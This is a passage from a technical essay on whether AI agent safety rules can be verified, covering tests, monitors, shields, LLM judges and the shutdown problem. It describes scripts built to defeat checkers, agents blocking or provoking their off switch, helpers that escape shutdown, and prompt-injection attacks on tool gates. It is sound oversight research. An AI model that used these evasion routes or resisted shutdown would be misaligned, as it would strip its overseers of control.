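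The guarantee from a clean test depends on whether the time limit applies to the script or only to the test. The Ethereum blockchain limits the computation each transaction can use, measured in gas, and a company could similarly stop every script at step $T$. A script that deletes nothing in $T$ steps will then never delete anything, provided that the limit also covers any other programs it starts or schedules. If the script may keep running after the test, a clean result doesn't guarantee anything about step $T+1$. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that counts down from a number $d$ and performs the forbidden operation at step $2d+3$. With $d=500$, that is step 1,003, so the program passes a 1,000-step test.

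No program can compute, from a script's length, a time limit long enough to catch every script of that length that will ever delete the backups. Such a limit exists because there are only finitely many scripts of any given length. But if a program could compute it, running each script for that long would show whether the script ever deletes the backups, which no program can decide for all scripts.

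### The cost of always being right

A checker that analyses a script's text might hope to finish sooner than a full run. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 shows that no checker can be right about every script and also much faster than running it. Suppose that a checker *D* takes a script and a limit $T$, and returns "safe" if the script deletes nothing within $T$ steps and "unsafe" otherwise. The following script, $d_T$, defeats *D* if *D* is too fast:

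1. It obtains its own text, using the technique behind quines.
2. It runs *D* on that text and the limit $T$.
3. If *D* returns "safe", $d_T$ deletes the backups. If *D* returns "unsafe", $d_T$ stops without deleting anything.

If *D* finishes early enough for $d_T$ to act on the verdict before step $T$, the verdict is wrong. An always-correct *D* must therefore take so long that $d_T$ reaches step $T$ before it can act on the verdict. By then $d_T$ has deleted nothing, so "safe" is the right answer. A checker that simulates the script for all $T$ steps gets this case right.

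If running *D* inside another program slows it down by at most a constant factor, then *D* needs at least $T/c$ steps to judge $d_T$ when $T$ is large, where $c$ is a constant that depends on *D*. The script stays short because it stores only the number $T$, a copy of *D* and a fixed wrapper. A limit of a trillion steps fits in 40 bits, and each extra bit doubles the limit, so the number of steps *D* needs can grow exponentially with the length of the script.

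Pérez-Acle concludes that, in the worst case, an always-correct check before execution cannot be faster than running the script in a sandbox by more than a constant factor. A check that is always faster than that must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. A company can use a quick check that sometimes declines to answer and refuse every script it cannot clear, as Linux does with kernel extensions. The theorem does not cover average running time.

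He also built these scripts for eight checkers and eight limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the script for the whole limit was right every time and took $T+1$ steps. The other seven were wrong every time. One simulated the script for half the limit, which left the script time to act on the verdict. Another searched its text for the forbidden operation, and a third always returned "unsafe".

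Whoever submits a script might attach evidence, called a certificate, to speed up the check. If the script deletes the backups at step one trillion, the number of that step is a certificate, but checking it by simulation still takes a trillion steps. Whether every such script has a short certificate that is quick to check is an open question in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. If every such script had one, every problem solvable in exponential time would have solutions that are quick to check.

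### Why finite memory does not help much

A real server has finite memory, so the question is decidable for it in principle even without a time limit. A machine with $m$ bits of memory, including the record of its place in the program, has at most $2^m$ states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, then after $2^m$ steps it has either stopped or repeated a state, and once it repeats a state it loops forever. A script that has not deleted the backups within $2^m$ steps will therefore never delete them.

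Waiting that long is rarely possible. A machine with 64 bits of memory, enough to store eight letters, has up to $1.8\times10^{19}$ states. Running through them all at a billion steps per second would take about 585 years. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has up to about $10^{2466}$ states.

No checker can avoid this long running time in every case. Pérez-Acle sets $T=2^m$ in the argument about $d_T$ and shows that any always-correct checker needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some script whose length is only proportional to $m$. The checker also needs nearly as much memory as the scripts it judges, because otherwise a script could run a copy of the checker in its own memory and do the opposite of the verdict. Time is the more serious obstacle, because a checker can simulate the script and count its steps with only about $2m$ bits.

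### How often does a short test miss a violation?

These bounds come from scripts designed to defeat a checker. To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. He tested them for between 4 and 4,096 steps on a simple machine with instructions for adding or subtracting one, comparing numbers, jumping to another line, publishing a value and performing the forbidden operation.

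To measure the errors, he needed to know each program's true status. He labelled a program only if it halted, it provably entered a loop, or its text settled the question, for instance by not containing the forbidden operation. He left the rest out of the error counts, which can only make the safety test look better, because a program that breaks the rule very late is hard to label.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule almost immediately. At every length, the median first violation came between steps 2 and 6. The table shows how many unsafe programs passed the test.

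| Steps tested | Unsafe programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 16 | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 | Two programs in the whole sample |
| 128 or more | None |

Longer programs required a longer horizon. At 8 steps, the test missed no unsafe programs with four instructions but almost a third of those with 24. The number of steps it took for 99% of unsafe programs to break the rule rose from 3 to 21 over the same range. A horizon of 128 steps was enough for this sample, but it might not be enough for longer programs.

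Allowing more steps did not stop the confidentiality test from failing some programs that leaked nothing, although the test missed no leaks from 128 steps upwards. At every horizon from 64 steps up, it failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. It wrongly failed 5,433 programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096. All of these programs publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit, but at a speed that depends on the bit. Suppose a script publishes a zero every two steps if the bit is 0 and every three steps if the bit is 1. After 6,000 steps, one report has 3,000 zeros and the other has 2,000, so the test finds a difference even though the complete reports are identical.

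A more lenient test could compare the reports only up to the length of the shorter one. It would pass these programs, but it would also pass a script that leaks the bit by publishing a zero if the bit is 0 and nothing if it is 1. This difficulty made both sides of the confidentiality rule impossible to confirm without a time limit.

Pérez-Acle infers that the hard cases are "adversarial rather than typical". This is a fair description of random programs, which seldom produce long delays, but engineers and coding agents write delays on purpose. A script that deletes each backup when it is 90 days old takes only a few lines, and may run for months before its first deletion. Training can also favour behaviour that a fixed test misses. Pérez-Acle says that his figures do not estimate how deployed agents behave, and that a different mix of programs would give different rates.

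### Can sampling check a randomised agent?

The programs in this experiment were generated at random but ran deterministically, so one run showed everything a program would do within the step limit. A trained agent usually samples its actions from its policy, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. If an agent tosses one coin at each of 100 steps, trying every sequence of tosses would take about $10^{30}$ runs. Instead, one can run the agent many times and count the violations.

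According to Nayebi's Proposition 5, a program can efficiently decide whether an agent and its environment are safe over a horizon of $H$ steps, where $H$ is at most polynomial in the length of the text describing them. The pair counts as safe if the probability of violating corrigibility within $H$ steps is exactly zero. The program runs in randomised polynomial time, which means that it may toss coins, takes a number of steps polynomial in the length of its input, and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Nayebi calls short horizons a "decidable island".

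In the proof, a verifier runs the pair many times and records 1 for each run with a violation and 0 for each run without one. A privacy mechanism adds random noise to each record. The verifier averages the results and returns "safe" if the average is below 1/4.

This test does not answer the question in the proposition. An agent that disables its off switch in one run out of a hundred is unsafe by Nayebi's definition, but the average will be close to 0.01, so the verifier will almost always return "safe". Extra runs make this error more likely, because they bring the average closer to 0.01.

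The proof also guarantees only that the average is within 1/2 of the true probability, so even a perfectly safe agent could score above 1/4. A moderate number of extra runs fixes this second problem. The repaired test can distinguish agents that never violate corrigibility from agents that do so at least half the time, but it cannot tell whether an agent's violation probability is exactly zero.

### Why the exact question is hard

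A better test is unlikely to rescue the proposition, because the exact question contains a famously hard problem. Take any logical formula built from variables $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ with "and", "or" and "not". Then build an agent that does the following:

1. It draws $n$ random bits, one for each variable.
2. If these values make the formula true, it disables its off switch.
3. Otherwise it idles, in an environment where idling violates nothing.

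If $s$ of the $2^n$ possible assignments make the formula true, the agent violates corrigibility with probability

$$\frac{s}{2^n}.$$

This is exactly zero if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment makes it true. A program that decided the exact safety question could therefore decide whether any given formula is unsatisfiable.

Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates that are quick to check, and here the certificate is an assignment that makes the formula true. The exact safety question is therefore coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every question in coNP. If Proposition 5 were true, randomised programs could decide in polynomial time whether any given formula is satisfiable, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

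The question is still decidable, since a program can try all $2^n$ assignments. Nayebi is right that a finite horizon removes the undecidability, but the proof does not show that the exact check is efficient. Nayebi also claims that an auditor could verify safety through a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. That argument relies on the same sampling test, so it has the same gap.

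Nayebi does not correct the proposition in later versions. The abstract of the November 2025 revision still states that safety over a finite horizon "can be certified in randomized polynomial time". The February 2026 workshop version restates the proposition, again with a probability of exactly zero, and refers readers to the longer paper for the proof.

Nayebi's informal summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, repeats the claim. According to results it describes from a companion paper, the resources needed to align agents that learn about the world by sampling can grow exponentially when rare events matter. Rare events cause the same problem for a safety check. For example, the agent with the formula disables its off switch about once in 1.1 trillion runs if its formula is true only when 40 bits are all 1.

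### How many clean runs are enough?

Sampling becomes useful if the company names a violation rate that it is willing to tolerate. Suppose the true rate is $p$ per run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no violation in $N$ runs is then

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}.$$

To exclude a rate of $p$ or more at 95% confidence, the company needs enough clean runs to make this probability at most 0.05. That gives

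$$N\ge\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

To exclude a rate of one in a million, the company needs about 3 million clean runs. If each run takes ten minutes, that is about 57 years on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand. Five clean runs are enough to exclude a rate of one half, the case that Nayebi's repaired test can handle. For the agent with the 40-bit formula, the company would need about 3.3 trillion runs, and each further bit would double the number.

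The 95% figure means that an agent with a violation rate of at least one in a million would produce 3 million clean runs at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent is safe. The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's real work. If an attacker can choose the request that triggers the violation, a low violation rate on ordinary requests provides little protection.

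In slides for a talk in January 2026, Nayebi recommended repeated audits over short horizons. Repetition can catch an agent whose behaviour has changed, as long as each audit starts from the agent's current state, including its memory. Restarting the agent would only test its first few steps again. But small risks add up over a long deployment. If the chance of a violation in each audited period is one in a million, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one violation over a million periods is about 63%.

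### What does discounting leave out?

Many reward functions already contain a gradual time limit in the form of the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose that $\gamma=0.99$ and every reward is between −1 and 1. The rewards after step $N$ can then change the return by at most

$$\sum_{k=N}^{\infty}\gamma^k=\frac{\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}=100\times0.99^N.$$

The steps after the first $N$ contribute less than 0.01 to the return when $N=917$. A program that can compute the reward for each step can therefore compute a deterministic agent's return to within 0.01 by simulating only the first 917 steps.

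This does not contradict the undecidability of the halting problem. Consider the script that simulates an arbitrary program and then deletes the backups, with a reward of −1 for the deletion and 0 otherwise. The return is exactly 0 if the simulated program never halts, and very slightly below 0 if it halts after a very long time. No program can always distinguish these two cases, but an answer of 0 is within 0.01 of the true return in both. An agent that uses such approximations to compare two options can choose the worse one only when their true returns differ by at most 0.02.

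The approximation works because late events have almost no weight, even when they are catastrophic. A deletion at step 1,000 lowers the return by only about 0.00004, although it happens in less than 17 minutes if each step takes one second. An assistant that earns one point now for starting a script therefore gains almost a full point, even if the script destroys the backups at that step.

A larger penalty only postpones the problem. The penalty for a deletion at step 2,000 has to be about 530 million points to cancel one point earned at the first step. Even with that penalty, a deletion at step 4,000 would have almost no effect on the return. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 gives later events more weight, but the return then takes more computation. With $\gamma=0.9999$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the program has to simulate about 138,000 steps to come within 0.01 of the true return.

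Discounting also weakens Nayebi's guarantee for an agent designed to be corrigible. The agent maximises a discounted sum of several rewards, with greater weights on deferring to people and preserving the off switch than on doing its task. If its learned rewards and its planning are slightly wrong, the upper bound on the probability of a violation in round $t$ is proportional to the error divided by $\gamma^t$. Nayebi can meet the theorem's conditions just by choosing the weights only if $\gamma$ is below 1/3, and relies on clipping the rewards when $\gamma$ is higher. With $\gamma=0.3$, the bound is about 170,000 times higher after ten rounds than at the start. The bound rises because a late violation reduces the agent's discounted reward so little that even a nearly optimal plan can include one.

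## Can the condition be checked while the agent runs?

A run-time monitor watches a script as it runs and can block an action, or stop the agent, before the action takes effect. It only has to recognise the command to delete the backups when the script issues it, not predict whether the script ever will.

The earlier script simulates *T* on *I* and then deletes the backups. If *T* never halts, the script never reaches the delete command, so the monitor has nothing to block. If *T* halts after a trillion steps, the monitor blocks the delete command that follows. The backups survive in both cases, without anyone having to determine whether *T* halts. A monitor only needs to catch violations, and Pérez-Acle proved that this is always possible for a "never" rule.

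### Which policies can a monitor enforce?

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) began the theory of such monitors. It describes a monitor that checks each step a program is about to take and terminates the program if the step would break the policy. The monitor has access to the steps so far but not to future ones. Whether a run breaks an enforceable policy must therefore depend only on that run, not on what the program might have done instead. Once a finite record breaks the policy, no later step may repair the violation, because the program might stop there. Every forbidden run must also break the policy after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these requirements are safety properties, which state that something never happens.

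One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and terminates the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. No monitor can enforce "answer every request eventually", because an answer could still come after any finite record of the run. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but the seller can still do nothing.

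There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. For example, it cannot ensure that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a server, because it can stop a program but not the clock. If the limit is ten execution steps instead, stopping the program also stops the count. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. The paper's monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because only the passage of time breaks that rule.

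A monitor must also be able to compute its verdicts. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checks that approve or reject a program before it runs. Those checks can enforce exactly the decidable policies. If a monitor can decide whether each finite record is acceptable, the policies it might enforce are those in $\Pi_1$, which include "never deletes the backups". But Hamlen and colleagues show that some policies in $\Pi_1$ are unenforceable, partly because an intervention can itself break the policy. They also note that a monitor, unlike a check made beforehand, may interrupt a program halfway through its work, and somebody then has to undo the part it completed.

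Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce some policies that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and a script complies if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. A monitor could run the script with and without the file, but it might have to pause forever to compare the runs, because equivalent runs need not match step for step. A rewriter can instead make the script's directory-listing command omit the file. Scripts that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer leak it. The company can similarly protect its secret bit by keeping it from the script, even though no procedure can confirm every script that would leak it.

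### A gate in front of irreversible actions

An assistant that sends emails and transfers money often cannot undo its actions. Ray studies a gate that examines each tool call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another call. The gate must be sound, meaning the calls it lets through never break the policy, and transparent, meaning it never alters the calls of an agent that complies with the policy.

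Call a finite record of calls acceptable if the agent could still continue it without breaking the policy. Ray proves that a computable gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy exactly when two conditions hold:

- The policy is a safety property that at least one endless sequence of calls satisfies.
- A program can decide whether any given finite record is acceptable.

If both conditions hold, the gate checks whether adding each proposed call would make the record unacceptable, and blocks the call if so. The record then always stays acceptable, and the gate never blocks an agent that complies.

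The conditions are also necessary. If the policy is not a safety property, some endless sequence of calls violates it even though every finite initial part of the sequence is acceptable. Each call, together with the calls before it, also begins some compliant sequence, so transparency requires the gate to allow it. The gate therefore allows the whole violating sequence. Decidability is necessary because a program can use the gate to check whether any finite record is acceptable. The program passes the record to the gate one call at a time, and the record is acceptable exactly when the gate allows every call.

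For any policy that meets these conditions, a reward function can use the same test to reward the assistant for shutting down if its next call would make the record unacceptable, and for continuing otherwise. The test reads a finite record and one proposed call, so the halting problem does not arise.

A cap on payments meets both conditions. Suppose the assistant may send each supplier at most $500 a day, and it has already sent one supplier $200 and then $250 today. If it proposes another $100, the total would be $550, so the gate blocks the transfer. The blocked $100 does not count toward the total because the money never moved. A transfer of $50 would then bring the total to exactly $500, so the gate allows it. The gate also needs a trustworthy clock to determine when a new day begins.

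The gate cannot enforce the rule "a confirmation follows every payment" because it is not a safety property. When the assistant proposes its first payment, the gate must decide before it knows whether a confirmation will follow. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an assistant that would have confirmed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the assistant has broken the rule and the gate cannot retrieve the money.

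Ray notes that a monitor able to hold actions back could enforce this rule by queuing each payment until the confirmation arrives. That works for an email in an outbox, but not for a transfer the bank has already made. The designer can also require the confirmation to come before each payment, which is a safety property that the gate can enforce.

### Can a program check the policy itself?

A rule that can never block anything probably contains a mistake, so a company with hundreds of rules may want to check for such rules. Ray proves that no program can do this for every policy if policies may use two counters that can be incremented, decremented and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any Turing machine, so a policy can block a call exactly when the simulated machine halts. The gate can still enforce such a policy, because it only has to update the counters for each proposed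 call.

The question becomes decidable for a restricted class of policies that includes payment caps, quotas and "send nothing after the user revokes access". In this class, counters only go up, the policy compares each counter only with fixed numbers, and the rules for one recipient never depend on another recipient's counters. The checker can treat all totals above a cap as the same, as a reward machine does, which leaves finitely many cases. It also needs to consider only one recipient, because a recipient who can trigger a rule can still trigger it when nobody else is involved. Ray shows that the question is then in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length. The check may still take exponential time.

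The restrictions exclude some sensible rules, such as "Never refund more than customers have paid." This rule compares two counters that only go up, but the difference between them can go up and down. Policies that allow such comparisons can regain the power that makes the question undecidable.

Basin and colleagues find a similar boundary for deciding whether a monitor can enforce a given policy at all. The problem is PSPACE-complete for policies written as finite automata and undecidable for policies written as automata with a stack.

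### When the forbidden act comes too late

Ray's model assumes that a blocked call leaves the outside world unchanged, so an acceptable record stays acceptable if the agent does nothing more. On a real server, however, damage can continue after the agent stops.

Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. To prevent two programs from using the resource at once, a monitor could reject any program that uses it after announcing that it has finished, but by then the other program may already have it. To reject the same programs in time, the monitor would have to determine at the announcement whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

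A car heading for a cliff poses the same problem, because it has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues use this example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) to introduce the shield, a monitor that plans ahead. To compute the shield, they turn a safety property and a finite model of the environment into a game. The agent chooses an action, the environment chooses any outcome the model permits, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches a forbidden state.

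Suppose that the server assistant can queue a clean-up job with the cloud provider, and that this job will wipe the backups. The model has five states:

| State | Assistant's action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Do other work, or shut down | Idle |
| Idle | Queue the job | Queued |
| Queued | Cancel the job | Idle |
| Queued | Wait, or shut down | Queued or Started |
| Started | Cancel the job | Idle or Deleting |
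| Started | Wait, or shut down | Deleting |
| Deleting | Any | Lost |
| Lost | Any | Lost |

The computation works backwards from the forbidden state:

1. Mark Lost as dangerous.
2. Mark Deleting, because every action there leads to Lost.
3. Mark Started, because every action there can lead to Deleting.
4. Stop, because the assistant can always return from Queued to Idle by cancelling, and can remain in Idle.

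The safe states are Idle and Queued, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are safe. It allows every action in Idle, including queueing the job, but only cancelling in Queued. A monitor that checked only for delete commands from the assistant would never intervene, because the provider's job does the deleting. If cancelling a queued job could also fail, Queued would be unsafe too, and the shield would have to prevent the assistant from queueing the job.

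Alshiekh and colleagues work through an example in which a controller must keep the water in a tank below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres can flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 the level could reach 100 before the valve may close.

The model must include everything the real environment can do. At PocketOS, a shield that protected only the backups would have let the assistant delete the main database if the shield's model had left out the fact that the provider would then wipe the backups too.

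### Why shields need a finite model

Each round of the backward computation either marks at least one new state or ends the search, so five states need at most five rounds. With infinitely many states, the search may never end. Stopping it early is unsafe because some unmarked states may be dangerous.

If nobody can interrupt a script once it has started, computing the safe states requires predicting whether the script will ever delete the backups. That is undecidable in general, so a faster method would not solve the problem.

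Unlimited numbers cause difficulties even without scripts. A state can then have infinitely many successors, as in the games that *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) analyses. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of a rule that compares values from different steps. The rule belongs to a class for which constructing a controller is undecidable. The paper's shields use a restricted language without such comparisons.

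A finite model can sometimes represent infinitely many values exactly. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) replaces comparisons such as "$x<10$" with true-or-false variables and records which combinations are possible. In its example, the environment supplies a number $x$ at each step and the agent responds with $y$. If $x$ is below 10, the next $y$ must be above 9, and if $x$ is at least 10, the current $y$ must not exceed $x$. If the inputs are 5 and then 10, the second response must therefore be exactly 10, and the shield corrects an agent that answers 11.

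For arbitrary scripts, a company can use a cruder model in which any script with access to the backups might delete them. The computation then finishes, but the shield blocks many harmless scripts.

### What if a fallible judge decides?

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal information?" In practice, a language model may have to answer them. The model gives each proposed call a score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false stops but lets more violations through. For any given rate of missed violations, the information available to the model determines the lowest rate of false stops that any rule can achieve.

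Seeing the context of a tool call can make a judge much better at detecting that the call is unauthorised. Ray took 123 tool calls and made two versions of each, changing only whether the instruction behind the call came from the user or from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance at telling which version is unauthorised. With the context included, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score 96.7% of the time, but one with 3 billion parameters did so only 56.1% of the time.

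A calibration certificate limits the risk from missed violations. The company collects examples of violations, measures how many the judge misses at each threshold, and chooses a threshold with a safety margin. If each episode has 100 steps, the company can keep the expected share of unsafe episodes below 5% by limiting the miss rate at each step to 0.05%. This limit applies to the average over episodes and over possible sets of examples, so it does not guarantee that any particular episode is safe. It also holds only if violations in use resemble the examples.

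The certificate doesn't limit false stops, so a gate that blocks everything can satisfy it. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones. With a 5% limit on misses for a single step, calibration gave every judge a gate that blocked everything, because the sample was too small. The method allows for one further violation that the judge might miss, so $n$ examples cannot certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$. Ray calibrated on half of the malicious instructions at a time, which is at most 18 examples, and 18 examples can certify only about 5.3%. The company with 100-step episodes would need at least 1,999 examples, with no misses among them.

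At a 10% limit, a gate that used the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. If two agents behave identically without a gate, one may stop after a block while the other tries a different violation. Scores from ungated runs cannot distinguish them. Ray therefore also ran an agent with the gate in place, on tasks in which some of the text it read contained malicious instructions:

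| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Episodes in which the attack succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The improvement with the larger judge could be due to chance. The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but largely by blocking most calls. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, its gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it.

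Many rules do not need a learned judge. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (*Reason Less, Verify More*, 2026) added four gates to an airline customer-service agent, each a short program that checked a proposed change against the booking database. The share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. One gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but another was right only 5% of the time, so a rule that a program can decide still needs testing. A correct block also does not complete the task, and the agent succeeded on only 33.1% of the tasks where at least one gate intervened.

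Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if a gate crashes, which avoids false stops caused by bugs in the gate. Blocking the call would usually be the better default before an irreversible deletion.

### Is stopping always safe?

In the five-state example, shutting down in Queued can lead to the backups being lost, because the job stays in the queue and nothing is left to cancel it. The shield handles this correctly because it treats shutdown as an action with consequences. A monitor that can only terminate the agent would make the loss more likely.

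Hamlen and colleagues show that a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a rule that requires some action before termination. Suppose the assistant has taken a database offline to repair it and must bring it back before shutting down. If the assistant tries to shut down early, terminating it also breaks the rule, because the database stays offline. Blocking a single call can also do harm. If the assistant moves money between accounts in two calls, a gate that allows the withdrawal but blocks the deposit leaves the money in neither account.

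A designer can sometimes change the environment so that stopping is safe. The cloud provider could cancel all queued jobs whenever the assistant shuts down. In the model, shutting down in Queued would then lead to Idle, and the shield would allow it.

Otherwise, the shutdown condition has to specify a procedure, such as "cancel every queued job, then stop". The procedure needs a limit on the number of steps, because "stop once you have finished cleaning up" allows an agent to clean up forever, and no finite record would show that it had broken the rule. With a limit of 20 steps, a monitor can terminate the agent at the twentieth, although some jobs may still be in the queue.

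## Does leaving the decision to a human avoid the problem?

A designer who cannot write down when the assistant must stop can give an operator a button and reward the assistant for stopping once the operator presses it. The shutdown condition is then "somebody has pressed the button". If every press appears in the assistant's observations, the classifier only has to check the record of those observations, rather than predict whether a script will delete the backups.

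Most corrigibility research rewards the assistant for stopping when a human presses a button. This avoids the halting problem in the reward for stopping, but certifying that the assistant won't interfere with the button raises it again. The operator also still has to decide when to press the button.

### What should the agent do about its button?

Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or switch it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five requirements on the utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does:

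1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A program can check from the record whether the assistant stopped after someone pressed the button, but checking that the assistant will never interfere with the button is harder. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every agent, whether that agent will ever disable its off switch.

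The same limit applies to the requirement about other agents, because the assistant could write a helper that simulates an arbitrary program *T* and stops checking the button if *T* halts. So no procedure can recognize every obedient helper with certainty. The company can avoid the question by having the operating system stop helpers from outside, whatever their code does. That works only if no helper can copy itself to a machine the company does not control.

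A designer might instead penalize interference with the button. The penalty is computable if it applies only to interference that appears in the record. However, Soares and colleagues expect a capable agent to search for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of interference does not cover. They would rather build an agent that never runs such a search.

### What counts as shutting down?

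Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a utility function describing safe shutdown, an assumption they call unrealistic. An agent that runs on one computer can save its state and turn off the power. If an agent is controlling heavy machinery on a building site, an immediate halt could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything it has started could keep parts of it active for days. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that suddenly stopping an agent in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous, and that stopping one that has outsourced its work to other agents may achieve nothing.

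Rewarding the agent for being off can also go wrong. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes a hypothetical agent that builds a second agent to make sure nobody ever turns the first one back on. Giving every outcome the same value leaves the agent's behaviour undefined, so it does not produce harmless inactivity either.

Some definitions of shutdown reintroduce the halting problem. The record shows whether the assistant's process has ended, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether anything the assistant started will ever act again, since a dormant helper could simulate *T* and resume work if *T* halts. A designer can settle for a computable list of steps, such as ending all the assistant's processes, cancelling its queued jobs and revoking its passwords.

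### How much should shutting down be worth?

Even with a clear definition of shutdown, the designer has to choose the reward for it. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and acts again. Its utility has two parts:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

Here $U_N$ scores the normal task and $U_S$ rewards shutting down.

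Suppose the assistant's job is worth 10 points, the operator has a 50% chance of pressing the button before the job is done, and shutting down after a press is worth $c$ points. The assistant can leave the button alone, block it, or misbehave so that the chance of a press rises to 90%. Blocking or misbehaving takes time and lowers the value of the finished job to 9. Leaving the button alone is worth $5+0.5c$ on average, blocking it is worth 9, and provoking a press is worth $0.9+0.9c$.

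| Points for shutting down | Leave it alone | Block it | Provoke a press | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 4.5 | Block |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | Leave |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 18.9 | Provoke |

The assistant leaves the button alone only if $c$ is between 8 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that whenever such manipulative actions exist, a low enough reward for shutdown makes the agent block the button, and a high enough reward makes it provoke people into pressing it. Provocation can be more dangerous than blocking, because an agent that cannot reach its button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

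No fixed value of $c$ is right for long. If the assistant is offered a job worth 30 points and $c$ is still 10, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and blocking it is worth 29. Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, therefore adjusts the reward for shutdown after each possible first action $a$. The adjustment is

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

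Adding $f(a)$ to $U_S$ gives the agent the same expected utility with or without a press, namely $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]$. In the example with the 10-point job, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and the other two actions are worth 9, whatever $c$ is. The assistant will not give up any points to change the chance of a press.

For the same reason, the assistant will not give up even a fraction of a point to keep its helpers obedient. Suppose making a helper respond to the button slightly delays the job and reduces the assistant's score by 0.01 points. The assistant will leave that feature out, however heavily $U_S$ penalises helpers that nobody can stop, because $f(a)$ compensates for the penalty.

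The technique also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula gives 10 and the agent builds the arm. Arbital's *Utility indifference* finds a similar fault in a version that gives the two parts of the utility fixed weights. With an asteroid approaching, that agent would commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, as if this made a hit less likely.

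### Indifference conflicts with sensible bets

A cleverer formula cannot remove every fault of this kind. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers two conditions that a designer would probably want:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action is better than another in the event of shutdown, and also better in the event of no shutdown, the agent prefers it, even if the two actions carry different chances of shutdown.

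The proof uses a war between two countries as its example, but the same numbers also apply to the assistant. Suppose the assistant can work boldly, which makes a shutdown likely, or cautiously, which makes one unlikely. It can also prepare either to be shut down or to carry on, and the preparation helps only if it guesses right.

| Plan | Utility if not shut down | Utility if shut down | Chance of shutdown | Expected utility |
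|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bold, prepares to carry on | 1.0 | 0.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| B: bold, prepares for shutdown | −0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 |
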